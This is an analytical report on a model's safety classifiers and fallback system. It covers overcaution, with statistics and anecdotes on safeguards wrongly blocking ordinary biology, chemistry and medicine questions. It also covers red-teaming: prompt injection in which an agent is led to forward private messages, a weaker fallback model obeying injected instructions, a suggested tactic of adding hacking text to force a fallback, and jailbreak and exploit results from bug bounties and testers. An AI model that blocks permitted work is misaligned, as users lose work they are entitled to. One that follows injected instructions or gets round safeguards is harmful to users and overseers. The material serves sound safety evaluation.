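A greeting may be blocked because the classifier also reads files, stored memory and the earlier conversation, any of which might contain something about biology or security. This may explain some of the oddest reports, but it is little help to a user who sees only a one-word message and a notice.

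These anecdotes can't show how common wrong blocks were, but an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to The Register that the safeguards were too strict and said the company was working to reduce false positives in biological research. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman. Anthropic has since greatly reduced the number of blocks.

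### How blocks change benchmark scores

Benchmarks can show more systematically how much blocks reduce performance, provided that the testers say how they counted the blocks. A tester can treat a block as a failure, accept the answer from Opus, or report the two models separately. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes all three approaches, and Anthropic's system cards add two comparisons between Fable and Mythos.

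| Test | How the testers counted a block | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | Accepted the answer from Opus 4.8 | Fable 5: 93.18% |
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | Failure | Fable 5: 55.56% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis) | Accepted the answer from Opus 4.8 | Fable 5: 53%, with 9% of questions refused |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated tasks by which model answered | Fable 5 alone: 22.8%; tasks diverted to Opus 4.8: 17.6% |
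| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Anthropic) | Opus 4.8 finished the task | Fable 5: 84.3%; Mythos 5: 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Anthropic) | Not stated | Fable 5.1: 55.8%; Mythos 5.1: 60.9% |

Fable 5 ranks second on GPQA when Opus's fallback answers count and 94th when they don't. Vals AI calculated both scores from questions it ran with fallback switched on, so the 37.62-point difference should be the share of questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus answered correctly. Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly by itself, so the safeguards can't have blocked more than 44.44%. These figures imply that the safeguards blocked between 38% and 44% of the questions, and that Opus answered at least 85% of the blocked ones correctly.

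The lower score is therefore a poor measure of Fable 5's scientific knowledge, but it is a fair indication of the results a developer would get without configuring a fallback. The higher score reflects what a user of Anthropic's apps would get, although Opus supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers.

The evaluators ran Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam in Claude Code, which recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%.

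GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks and almost the same share of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, so the diverted tasks were apparently no harder for it. This suggests that the drop was not caused by harder tasks. The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If the safeguards diverted 35% of tasks, as the evaluators reported, Fable 5's overall pass rate should have been about 21.0%, but they gave it as 22.0%. They may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

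Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic ran each model on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and reported that safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, which Opus 4.8 then finished. If those trials had been typical and Opus had performed as well on them as on the whole test, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%, but it scored 84.3%. If the safeguards caused the entire 3.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an interruption lowered a trial's chance of success by about 18 percentage points on average.

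Switching to Opus mid-task may be worse than starting with Opus, because Opus has to take over work that another model planned and half finished. The blocked tasks may also be ones on which Opus is especially weak. The gap could also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.6 times its standard error with about 445 trials per model.

The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a little more certain. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 ten times and Fable 5.1 fifteen times on each of 66 tasks, and the difference of 5.1 points is about twice its standard error. The rate at which the classifiers fired is harder to infer, because Anthropic's account of the test doesn't include what happened after a block. If blocked trials were typical of all trials and counted as failures, blocks in about 8% of trials would explain the gap. If Opus finished the blocked trials, the classifiers must have fired considerably more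 often.

The safeguards had much less effect on ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Fable 5 scored 95% and Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. Terminal-Bench includes more tasks close to science and system administration, where the classifiers are more likely to fire.

### Weaknesses introduced by the fallback model

A fallback can make a task less safe as well as less likely to succeed. The clearest evidence comes from tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an agent summarising a user's inbox might read an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's private messages. If the agent obeys, the attack has succeeded, even though the user asked for nothing harmful.

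For Fable 5.1, Anthropic published results of such tests with the fallback switched on for the first time, and included Fable 5 and Opus 5 for comparison. The table gives Fable 5.1's results without the additional probes Anthropic uses to detect injected instructions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share handled by a fallback model | Successful attacks on the fallback model | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself |
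|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks | 23% | 1 in 1,653 attempts | 4 in 5,471 attempts |
| Coding, automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% of attempts | 0 in 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | About 64% | All the successes | 0 in 2,826 |
| Controlling a computer | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browsing the web | 16% | 21 | 8 |

The fallback made no measurable difference on the fixed set of attacks, which Gray Swan had collected from public competitions. In coding, every successful attack came in an attempt that fell back to Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of all attempts, so it must have succeeded in nearly 90% of those that Opus 4.8 handled. The weaker attacker succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts against Fable 5.1, but in only 0.3% against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, which never fell back in that test.

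In the browsing tests, Anthropic made 1,100 attempts, of which about 11% fell back to Opus 4.8 and 5% to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 obeyed the hidden instructions in 20 of the attempts it handled (roughly 17%), Opus 5 in one (roughly 2%), and Fable 5.1 itself in a little under 1%.

The tests probably exaggerate the difference. Gray Swan trained its automated coding attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, the version just before the fallback model, Opus 4.8. This gave both an advantage against Opus 4.8. The attempts that caused a fallback also involved different material from those that didn't. Still, a real attacker could prepare in the same way, because Opus 4.8 is available to the public.

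The choice of Opus 4.8 probably reflects a conflict between limiting hacking ability and resisting deception. Anthropic wants a model with limited hacking ability to answer blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 has its own classifier that passes some of these requests to Opus 4.8. But the older model is also easier to deceive, so when suspicious text in a file triggers a classifier, the file may go to the model most likely to obey that text. An attacker might even add text about hacking to cause the switch, although these tests did not examine that tactic separately.

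Anthropic adds probes that look for injected instructions, which cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. In browsing, combining those probes with a check on the agent's actions stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. With the same protection, one attack on the original Fable 5 succeeded, after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

Fallback can also result in an answer to a harmful request that the main model would have refused. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated conversations to look for harmful behaviour, and Fable 5.1 with fallback scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 without it. In some cases the classifier sent a harmful request to an older model, which answered it, whereas Mythos 5.1 would have declined. The older model is less able to give dangerous help, so the practical harm may be small. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers.

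### Why the combination needs its own tests

Because of these effects, a developer can't establish how the public product behaves by testing the main model alone. If *r* is the share of attempts that a fallback model handles, and each model has its own failure rate on the attempts it receives, then

product's failure rate = (1 − *r*) × main model's failure rate + *r* × fallback model's failure rate.

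For the stronger coding attacker, *r* was about 0.64. The main model's failure rate was zero and the fallback model's was about 89%, so the product failed about 57% of the time. A test of Fable 5.1 with its classifiers switched off might have found no failures.

Testers have to run whole tasks with the classifiers and fallback working as they do for users, and record which model was running when something went wrong. Testing the two models separately wouldn't be enough, because the classifiers decide which attempts each model receives, and these may be much harder or easier than average. A model that takes over midway also inherits the other model's plan and any malicious instructions already in the conversation.

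They also have to repeat the tests when the provider changes a threshold or chooses a different fallback model, even if the main model stays the same. A classifier that fires less often on harmless code, for example, could make coding agents more resistant to prompt injection, because Opus 4.8 would handle fewer of their tasks. Developers using the API can avoid Opus 4.8 by leaving fallback off. For an agent with access to private messages, a refusal that stops the task may be safer than letting a more easily deceived model finish it.

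## Measuring how often the safeguards fire

How much fallbacks matter to users depends on how often they happen. The best-known figure for Fable 5, which Anthropic gave at launch, is less than 5% of sessions. Measuring this rate involves several choices about how to count firings, and different choices can produce very different percentages from the same week of traffic.

### What a published rate counts

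The table lists the main choices and what Anthropic disclosed about each in the launch post.

| Choice | Possible answers | Launch figure for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Requests, sessions, users or organisations | Sessions, which the post does not define |
| Event | A classifier firing, a fallback or any refusal | "Trigger" in one sentence, "fallback" in another |
| Repeat firings | Count every one, or only the first in a session | Only the first, because the figure is a share of sessions |
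| Categories | Each subject separately, or all together | All together |
| Products | Chat app, programming tool, API or a mix | Not stated |
| Dates | Any period | "Early data", without dates |
| Sample size | Any number | Not stated |

A session is hard to define. In a chat app, it could be a whole conversation or a single sitting, so a user who returns to yesterday's conversation might count as one session or two. Requests to the API arrive separately, and the provider has to decide which ones belong together. A program that summarises 10,000 scientific abstracts, one per request, could count as one session or as 10,000.

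The measured rate depends on which event is counted, because a conversation in Anthropic's apps stays with Opus after a block. If a classifier fires on the tenth of 50 requests and the user never switches back, the classifier has fired on 2% of the requests, but Opus answers 41 of them, or 82%.

Anthropic has used several units besides sessions. In the passage Willison quotes, it estimated the share of traffic and the share of organisations affected by the hidden safeguard on AI development. In August, it reported 85% fewer biology fallbacks. In September, it described the same update as 85% fewer firings on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower category. Both statements can be true if such questions caused nearly all the biology fallbacks in its tests.

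The September announcement also describes the cybersecurity improvement as both 60% fewer false positives and around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. The second figure is an average that counts repeat interventions within a session, so it can fall even if the share of sessions affected stays the same. If 40 of 1,000 sessions used to have five interventions each and now have two, interventions per session have fallen by 60%, but the safeguards still interrupt 4% of sessions.

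### From requests to sessions

A rate per request and a rate per session are related through the length of the session. Let *p* be the chance that a single request triggers a safeguard. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − *p*. If requests are independent, the chance that none of *n* requests triggers one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one firing is

session rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

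The middle column below applies this formula to a request rate of 0.1%. The last column works backwards from a session rate of 5%.

| Requests in the session | Sessions affected if *p* = 0.1% | Value of *p* that would affect 5% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.010% |

Safeguards that fire in 5% of sessions could be firing on one request in 100 or one in 10,000, depending on how many requests each session contains.

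The personal blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (cozypet) argues that 5% is reassuring for someone asking questions in a chat box but means something different for an agent that makes hundreds of calls over several hours. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose 95% of sessions are chats of five requests, 5% are agent runs of 500, and *p* is 0.1% for both. The safeguards would interrupt about 39% of the agent runs but only about 2.4% of all sessions. The provider could truthfully advertise a rate well under 5% while customers with long-running agents lost the main model in about two in five runs. These customers are not a marginal group, since Anthropic promoted Fable 5 particularly for long tasks.

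The formula is only a rough guide, because requests in a session are not independent. A person planning a genetics experiment asks several questions about genetics, while someone editing a novel may never touch on a blocked subject. Suppose every session has 50 requests. In the 1% of sessions that concern a sensitive subject, each request has a 10% chance of triggering a safeguard, and in the other 99% no request triggers one. The average rate per request is again 0.1%, so the formula gives 4.9% of sessions affected. The true share is just under 1%, because all the firings occur in the sessions on sensitive subjects.

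When sessions are equally long, this kind of clustering always makes the overall session rate lower than the formula predicts. But the formula underestimates the chance of an interruption for people in the sensitive sessions, putting it at 4.9% when it is over 99%.

### Concentration among users

When safeguard triggers cluster by subject, they also cluster by person, because a biologist asks about biology every day. The next table shows a hypothetical mix of 100,000 sessions under a broad biology block.

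| | Ordinary users | Biologists | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 97,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with a firing | 970 | 2,700 | 3,670 |
| Session rate | 1% | 90% | 3.7% |

The 3.7% average is far from the rate for either group. If each person has 20 sessions a month, an ordinary user triggers the safeguards about once every five months, while a biologist triggers them 18 times a month. Biologists account for 3% of sessions and 74% of firings.

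The rate also depends on whether the provider counts sessions or users. Over a month, about 18% of the ordinary users and practically all the biologists would trigger a safeguard at least once, and together they make up 21% of all users. The provider could report either "3.7% of sessions" or "21% of users" from the same records, and readers could not tell from either figure that biologists can hardly use the product.

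An average can also improve because the most affected users have left. If the biologists in this example give up and move to a competitor, the session rate falls from 3.7% to 1% with no change to the safeguards. To rule this out, a provider has to follow the same users over time or report the rate separately for each profession or subject.

Providers can fairly easily calculate rates for individual users. In their bounty programme, Cunningham and colleagues calculated each participant's refusal rate and counted only the queries of those above 5%, because the others might not have been trying to break the system. Anthropic could use the same kind of calculation to report how many of its users meet a block in, say, more than half of their sessions.

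### Base rates and precision

The share of firings that are correct depends heavily on how rare misuse is. Suppose two systems each screen the same million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and both catch 95% of the harmful ones. One wrongly fires on 4% of harmless sessions and the other on 0.05%.

| | False positive rate 4% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Right blocks | 95 | 95 |
| Misses | 5 | 5 |
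| Wrong blocks | 39,996 | 500 |
| All firings | 40,091 | 595 |
| Trigger rate | 4.0% | 0.06% |
| Precision | 0.24% | 16% |

The system with the lower false positive rate is far better for users because it blocks one-eightieth as many harmless sessions as the other, though about five in six of its firings are still on harmless sessions. It is no better at stopping misuse, because each system misses five harmful sessions.

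The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before a firing, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A firing multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false positive rate:

odds after a firing = odds before × (catch rate ÷ false positive rate).

For the first system the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.04, or about 24, which gives odds of 1 to 421. For the second it is 0.95 ÷ 0.0005, or 1,900, which gives odds of about 1 to 5. A firing from the second system is much stronger evidence of misuse, but if a provider closed accounts after a single firing, most of those accounts would still belong to innocent people.

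Precision also rises with the amount of misuse, even if the classifier is no more accurate. If 1,000 of the million sessions were harmful instead of 100, precision would rise from 0.24% to 2.3% in the first system and from 16% to about 66% in the second. A provider that reports higher precision may therefore have a better classifier or more misuse.

Misuse is rare, which may explain why Anthropic treats "fewer false positives" and "fewer interventions" as nearly the same thing. If 99.8% of firings are wrong blocks, as in the first system, cutting firings by 60% must cut wrong blocks by about 60%. But this assumes that only blocks on harmful sessions are correct. If blocking dual-use work within the classifier's scope also counts as correct, correct blocks are much more common, and the percentage reductions in firings and wrong blocks can differ widely.

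### Running a classifier silently on live traffic

The most direct way to estimate a trigger rate before launch is to run the classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything. The estimate then reflects what people actually ask, and the classifier's mistakes don't affect users. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 0.05% figure this way.

A silent run's main bias is that it blocks nothing, so users don't react as they would to a live safeguard. When a live safeguard wrongly blocks a request, the user may reword it five times and set off five more firings, whereas a silent run would record only one. Another user may give up, which prevents any firings the rest of the session would have caused. A live fallback also moves the conversation to another model, while in a silent run the original model continues and the classifier may keep flagging the conversation. The same classifier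 can therefore have different firing rates in live and silent runs, particularly if repeat firings are counted.

In the main text, Cunningham and colleagues describe their measurement as a month-long silent run, but in an appendix caption they attribute the refusal rates of all four systems to the first week after deployment. The caption may be accurate only for the older systems. If so, the paper compares a month of silent operation with single weeks of live use, and part of the small difference between the systems could come from the different measurement methods.

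A silent run also uses traffic to an existing model. People bring different work to a more capable one, so traffic to an older Claude model is an imperfect guide to how often the same classifier would fire on Fable 5. Use by early customers is a better guide, but early customers don't represent the public. Those Anthropic names in the Fable 5 launch post include the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, whose staff probably ask few questions about biology. If the "early data" came largely from companies like these, the launch figure could understate the rate among the public.

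### Labelling firings and counting appeals

A silent run gives the total number of firings but not the share that were mistakes. To estimate that share, reviewers label a random sample of firings as correct or mistaken. Multiplying the mistaken share by the trigger rate gives an estimate of how often the safeguards fire by mistake across all sessions. Since nearly all sessions are harmless, this is almost the same as the false positive rate.

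The result depends on the labels. In its post on judging jailbreaks, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and exploit development, which Fable 5 also blocks.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks "a large fraction" of them as a safety margin.
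- Benign use, such as debugging, analysing logs or studying for a security certificate, which the classifiers are not intended to block.

The share of firings that were mistakes depends on whether low-risk requests count as mistakes. For example, if reviewers labeled 400 firings and found 10 prohibited, 50 high-risk, 200 low-risk and 140 benign requests, 35% of the firings would be mistakes if only benign requests counted, and 85% if low-risk requests counted as well.

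Labelling can show whether the classifier fired within its scope, but it is much less reliable for judging whether the user was dangerous, because a legitimate penetration test and an attack can read the same. A well-disguised attack that the classifier rightly blocked may even be recorded as a false positive.

Reviewers also need access to the conversations to identify false positives, which is one reason Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days. Since September, however, eligible business customers have been able to use the model without Anthropic keeping their data. Under an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, these customers store the data themselves and by default carry out any human review. Anthropic developed the arrangement with companies in healthcare, finance and other industries. If hospitals' data drop out of Anthropic's sample, the company could underestimate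 how often the biology classifier interrupts medical work.

Appeals from users are easier to collect and can reveal a problem within hours, such as an ordinary question about protein suddenly causing a fallback, but they are a poor basis for estimating a rate. Most people who run into one puzzling block will probably rephrase and move on, while someone who runs into ten in a day is more likely to complain. A more prominent feedback button could double the number of appeals even if the classifier stayed the same. Attackers also have a reason to appeal, since a successful appeal might loosen the safeguard. People who use Claude through another company's product may not know that a block occurred, and the hidden safeguard on AI development could not have produced any appeals.

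### How large a sample has to be

Even an unbiased sample leaves some uncertainty. For a rate *r* measured on *N* independent sessions, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *N*).

If the safeguards fire in 4% of 10,000 sessions, the true rate is probably between about 3.6% and 4.4%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

The same sample is too small to measure a rate like 0.05% precisely. It would contain about five firings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%. A million sessions would contain about 500 firings and narrow the range to 0.046% to 0.054%. If a sample of *N* sessions contains no firings, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *N*.

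The formula understates the margin of error when firings cluster by person, because it assumes that sessions are independent. In the mix of ordinary users and biologists, suppose the 10,000 sessions come from 500 people with 20 sessions each. On average 15 of them will be biologists, but a random draw could easily include 8 or 22, and each biologist adds about 18 firings. The margin of error is then about 1.3 percentage points, more than three times what the formula gives. The measured rate could fall anywhere between 2.3% and 5.0% even if the procedure is sound. Adding more sessions from the same 500 people would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because it comes mainly from how many of them are biologists.

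Labelled samples have a similar problem when right blocks are very rare. In the system with a precision of 0.24%, a sample of 400 firings would contain about one right block on average, and 39% of such samples would contain none. Measuring that precision to within a quarter of its value would take about 26,000 labels. At a precision of 16%, 400 labels give a margin of error of under four percentage points. A provider with a broad block can therefore learn from a few hundred labels that nearly all its firings are wrong, but it needs far more to learn how many are right.

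### Harmless prompt sets and the over-refusal results

A provider can avoid much of the uncertainty about users by testing each version on the same set of harmless prompts, so that a change in the result reflects a change in the system. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that the rate at which Anthropic's classifiers fired on a benchmark called FrontierBench fell from 42% to 5%, while the classifiers on OpenAI's Sol model never fired on it. Such a comparison is hard to make with live traffic because the two companies' customers ask different things. But a benchmark rate applies only to that benchmark's tasks, and a provider that tunes its classifier on a prompt set can improve the score without helping users much.

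In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic published the model's over-refusal rate on a set of single requests that are sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer. The rate is the share of these requests that the model declined to engage with. The set covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages.

| Where the model ran | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
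| API, with no system prompt | 0.01% ± 0.01 | 0.03% ± 0.02 | 0.35% ± 0.04 | 0.40% ± 0.05 |
| claude.ai | 0.49% ± 0.07 | Not offered there | 0.49% ± 0.05 | 0.91% ± 0.08 |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions given to the model before the user's request. The instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, probably account for most of the difference between Fable 5's two results. For example, shortly before launch Anthropic told the model there to decline to give specific doses of illegal drugs. The added caution also reduced harmful responses. On a companion set of harmful requests, Anthropic judged 3.06% of responses harmful without the system prompt and 1.49% on claude.ai.

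Judging by these results, Fable 5 hardly ever refuses a reasonable request. But in an outside test by seconds0, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the safeguards blocked every high-school biology exam question, 9 of 15 college chemistry questions and 8 of 15 college medicine questions.

The number of prompts is unlikely to explain the contrast. If Anthropic's ± figures are 95% margins, a margin of 0.07 points implies about 38,000 responses, and a rate of 0.01% would then mean about four refusals. The contents of the prompt set are a more likely explanation. If one of 16 equal-sized areas had consisted of biology questions, and the system had refused half of them, the overall rate would have been about 3%, hundreds of times higher than the published result. So either the set contained very few questions that the biology classifier blocks, or Anthropic did not count those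 blocks as refusals.

Anthropic gives separate results for areas including child safety, self-harm and disordered eating, where the main worry is that the model itself will be too cautious. Anthropic also ran Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching active, but it is unclear from the card how it scored a fallback. If Opus answered a blocked question, the test may have recorded a helpful response and no refusal. That would correctly show that the user got an answer, but not that the answer came from a less capable model.

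A specialist could be refused far more often than a typical user of the same model. Someone who sends 30 requests a day and is refused at the claude.ai rate of 0.49% would see about one refusal a week. A medical student who sends 30 questions a day, each in a new conversation, would see about 16 blocks a day if those questions triggered blocks as often as the college medicine questions did.

The outside test also has limits. It used the first 15 questions from each subject rather than a random selection, sent each one separately through Claude Code, and tested the classifiers at only one point in time, before the August update. With 15 questions, a result of 8 blocked is compatible with a true rate from 30% to 75%. None of the 15 computer security questions were blocked, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. Multiple-choice questions also reveal little about how the cybersecurity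 classifier treats practical work.

A provider could easily overcome these limits. With about 400 randomly chosen questions in each subject, it could measure a block rate near 50% to within five percentage points. Sixteen subjects would need 6,400 questions, a fraction of the number of responses Anthropic already seems to collect, judging by its margins of error. Anthropic would also need to report each subject separately and count fallbacks as well as refusals.

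## Testing whether the safeguards catch misuse

Measuring how often the safeguards miss misuse requires harmful prompts, since harmless ones only show how often the safeguards interfere with legitimate use. Anthropic has published two kinds of test. In one, a model attempts dangerous tasks without disguising them. In the other, skilled people and automated systems try to bypass the safeguards to get dangerous help. The results below concern cybersecurity and are a poor guide to how hard the biology classifiers are to bypass.

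### When nobody hides the purpose

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task uses one of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed version and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Automatic checks record which of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic ran each task ten times, and in half of the runs a prompt urged the model to continue whenever it stopped early.

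Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. Three misses in 410 runs is a miss rate of 0.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.15% to 2.1%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because ten runs on the same flaw are not independent. One flaw whose misuse is unusually hard for the classifier to detect could account for all three misses. But the model may have got stuck in those runs and done nothing worth flagging, and Anthropic doesn't say how far it got.

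A miss rate of 0.7% shows that the classifiers detect this kind of work very well, but that alone would not stop someone persistent. If runs were independent, a person who openly made the same request 100 times would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one run past the safeguards, with a range of 14% to 88% across the interval for the miss rate. That person would also trigger the safeguards about 99 times, which should attract attention.

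Fable 5 has its full capabilities until the classifier flags a run, which took 27 turns on average. In that time it could read the patch, locate the flaw and perhaps reproduce the crash. Some runs must have lasted longer. If every turn had the same chance of causing a flag, half the runs would end by turn 19, but one in ten would continue past turn 61. A short attack might finish before the classifier had seen enough to recognise it.

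Those early turns help an attacker only if they produce something weaker models can't. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reached 10.75 milestones on average and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its classifiers fire so consistently, which suggests that the early turns add little. However, Anthropic chose not to report Fable 5's own scores. A more direct test would count the milestones reached before each flag.

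### The red-teaming tasks and results

To test the safeguards against determined attackers, Anthropic wrote offensive tasks, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and compromising a target system. The tasks range from a few actions to long sessions. Anthropic made them easy enough for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to complete in most cases, so that a failure would result from the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

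The company thought its classifiers could be broken, but that leading experts would need several days of continuous attacks to do it. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks and less about task-specific ones, which an attacker would have to develop again for each new task.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
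| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one approach, about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
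| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

None of the attackers in the table found a universal jailbreak. Results for lesser jailbreaks varied much more and depended heavily on who was attacking and what counted as success.

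### The two bug bounties

Anthropic ran both bounties with Gray Swan. Participants worked in a version of Claude Code, where they could write their own system prompt and use extra tools, including other AI models, but the model being tested had to do all the key intellectual work.

The public bounty's two successes were on simpler tasks with legitimate as well as harmful uses. Anthropic estimates that participants spent 1,000 hours in total, which is one success per 500 hours, though with only two successes the true figure could be anywhere from about 140 to 4,100 hours. If the 1,000-hour estimate is right, participants made about 100 attempts per hour of effort, so most attempts must have been small variations on the one before.

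The private bounty is the more direct evidence, because participants attacked Fable 5 itself. It was also small and brief, partly because participants had to pass verification. Nobody succeeded, and Anthropic turned it into hourly-paid work to keep people interested. Unpaid failures discourage participants, so a bounty on a hard target may end because they lose interest before they run out of ideas. An attacker who expects to make money may persist for longer.

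Anthropic acknowledges other limits. Unlike a real attacker, participants could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The public bounty also used a different probe, so its results may not carry over exactly to Fable 5.

### The automated attacker

Anthropic's automated attacker had some of the advantages that the bounty participants lacked. It was a version of Opus 4.7 that had not been trained to refuse. In each run, it tried to complete one short cyber task through the target model, and it could go back or start again whenever a safeguard blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks when the target was Opus 4.7, 57% when it was Opus 4.8 and 5% when it was Fable 5.

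That is a large improvement, but part of it reflects a change in scope. The Opus models' usual safeguards blocked less cyber work than Fable 5's, so some of the work counted in their 73% and 57% may have been allowed. And if the classifiers' training data included automated attacks from this attacker or a closely related one, an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a serious weakness, because some tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. SC Media gives the exact success rates as 5.4% for Fable 5 and 56.6% for Opus 4.8, and quotes the company as calling the tasks "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". Anthropic added that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks. The simplicity of the tasks suggests that each success does little harm, but it also makes the 95% failure rate less reassuring,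 since a person could do many of those tasks without Fable 5.

The success rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per task or per turn. If every run used its full 400 turns and each turn had the same chance of completing the task, a 5% success rate per task would correspond to about 0.013% per turn. That is closer to the public bounty's 0.002% per attempt. A reader who saw only "5%" and "0.002%" might conclude that the automated attacker was 2,500 times as effective.

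### What the experts achieved

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, made the fastest published progress. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still modifying the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

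The Institute said its results were interim and its times don't measure "the relative robustness" of the safeguards, since it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks in a short testing window. The times could overstate or understate that robustness. For example, much of the time went into building methods that the testers can now reuse, so a later attempt could be quicker.

The result is mixed when measured against Anthropic's own expectation. The safeguards kept the Institute from reliably completing long tasks in the two or three days it had, but they failed on single questions in less than a day. If long agent tasks are the main route to widespread abuse, as Anthropic believes, the safeguards were strongest where it mattered most. But a single answer can still be valuable to an attacker who already has the skill to use it.

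Trajectory Labs produced an exploit for a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, the most serious task completed in full. It had developed the approach on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. It also completed several simpler tasks, but the jailbreaks it used for them didn't work on other tasks. About five days of work with a published attack method produced answers to some single questions and limited progress on agent tasks.

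The Firefox result is harder to interpret because Trajectory Labs used Opus 4.8. With no additional safeguards, that model produced a full exploit in only 8.8% of attempts on Anthropic's Firefox test, while Mythos 5 did so in 88.4%. An attacker would gain far more if the same approach worked on Fable 5, but it is unclear whether it would, since Fable 5 has its own probe.

10a Labs, one of the two firms that had no success, found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces appeared together, not just to risky words. ALICE, the other firm, couldn't complete any of the tasks but found that the classifiers blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently.

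None of the 30 public jailbreaks that the unnamed partner tried got Fable 5 to comply with a harmful single request about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences. The Institute got answers to similar single questions within hours, using methods it had developed itself. A provider that tested only with public jailbreaks would have missed this weakness.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an independent study of a wider range of harms, tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. It found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks but had more remaining weaknesses than aggregate figures suggest.

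Public claims of jailbreaks are harder to assess. After a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic's records should show which model answered a request, but a reader can't tell from a screenshot whether a weaker fallback model wrote the response.

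### The same tests on Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs attacked the public Fable 5.1 model itself, which makes its results more relevant than those from the Opus variant. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

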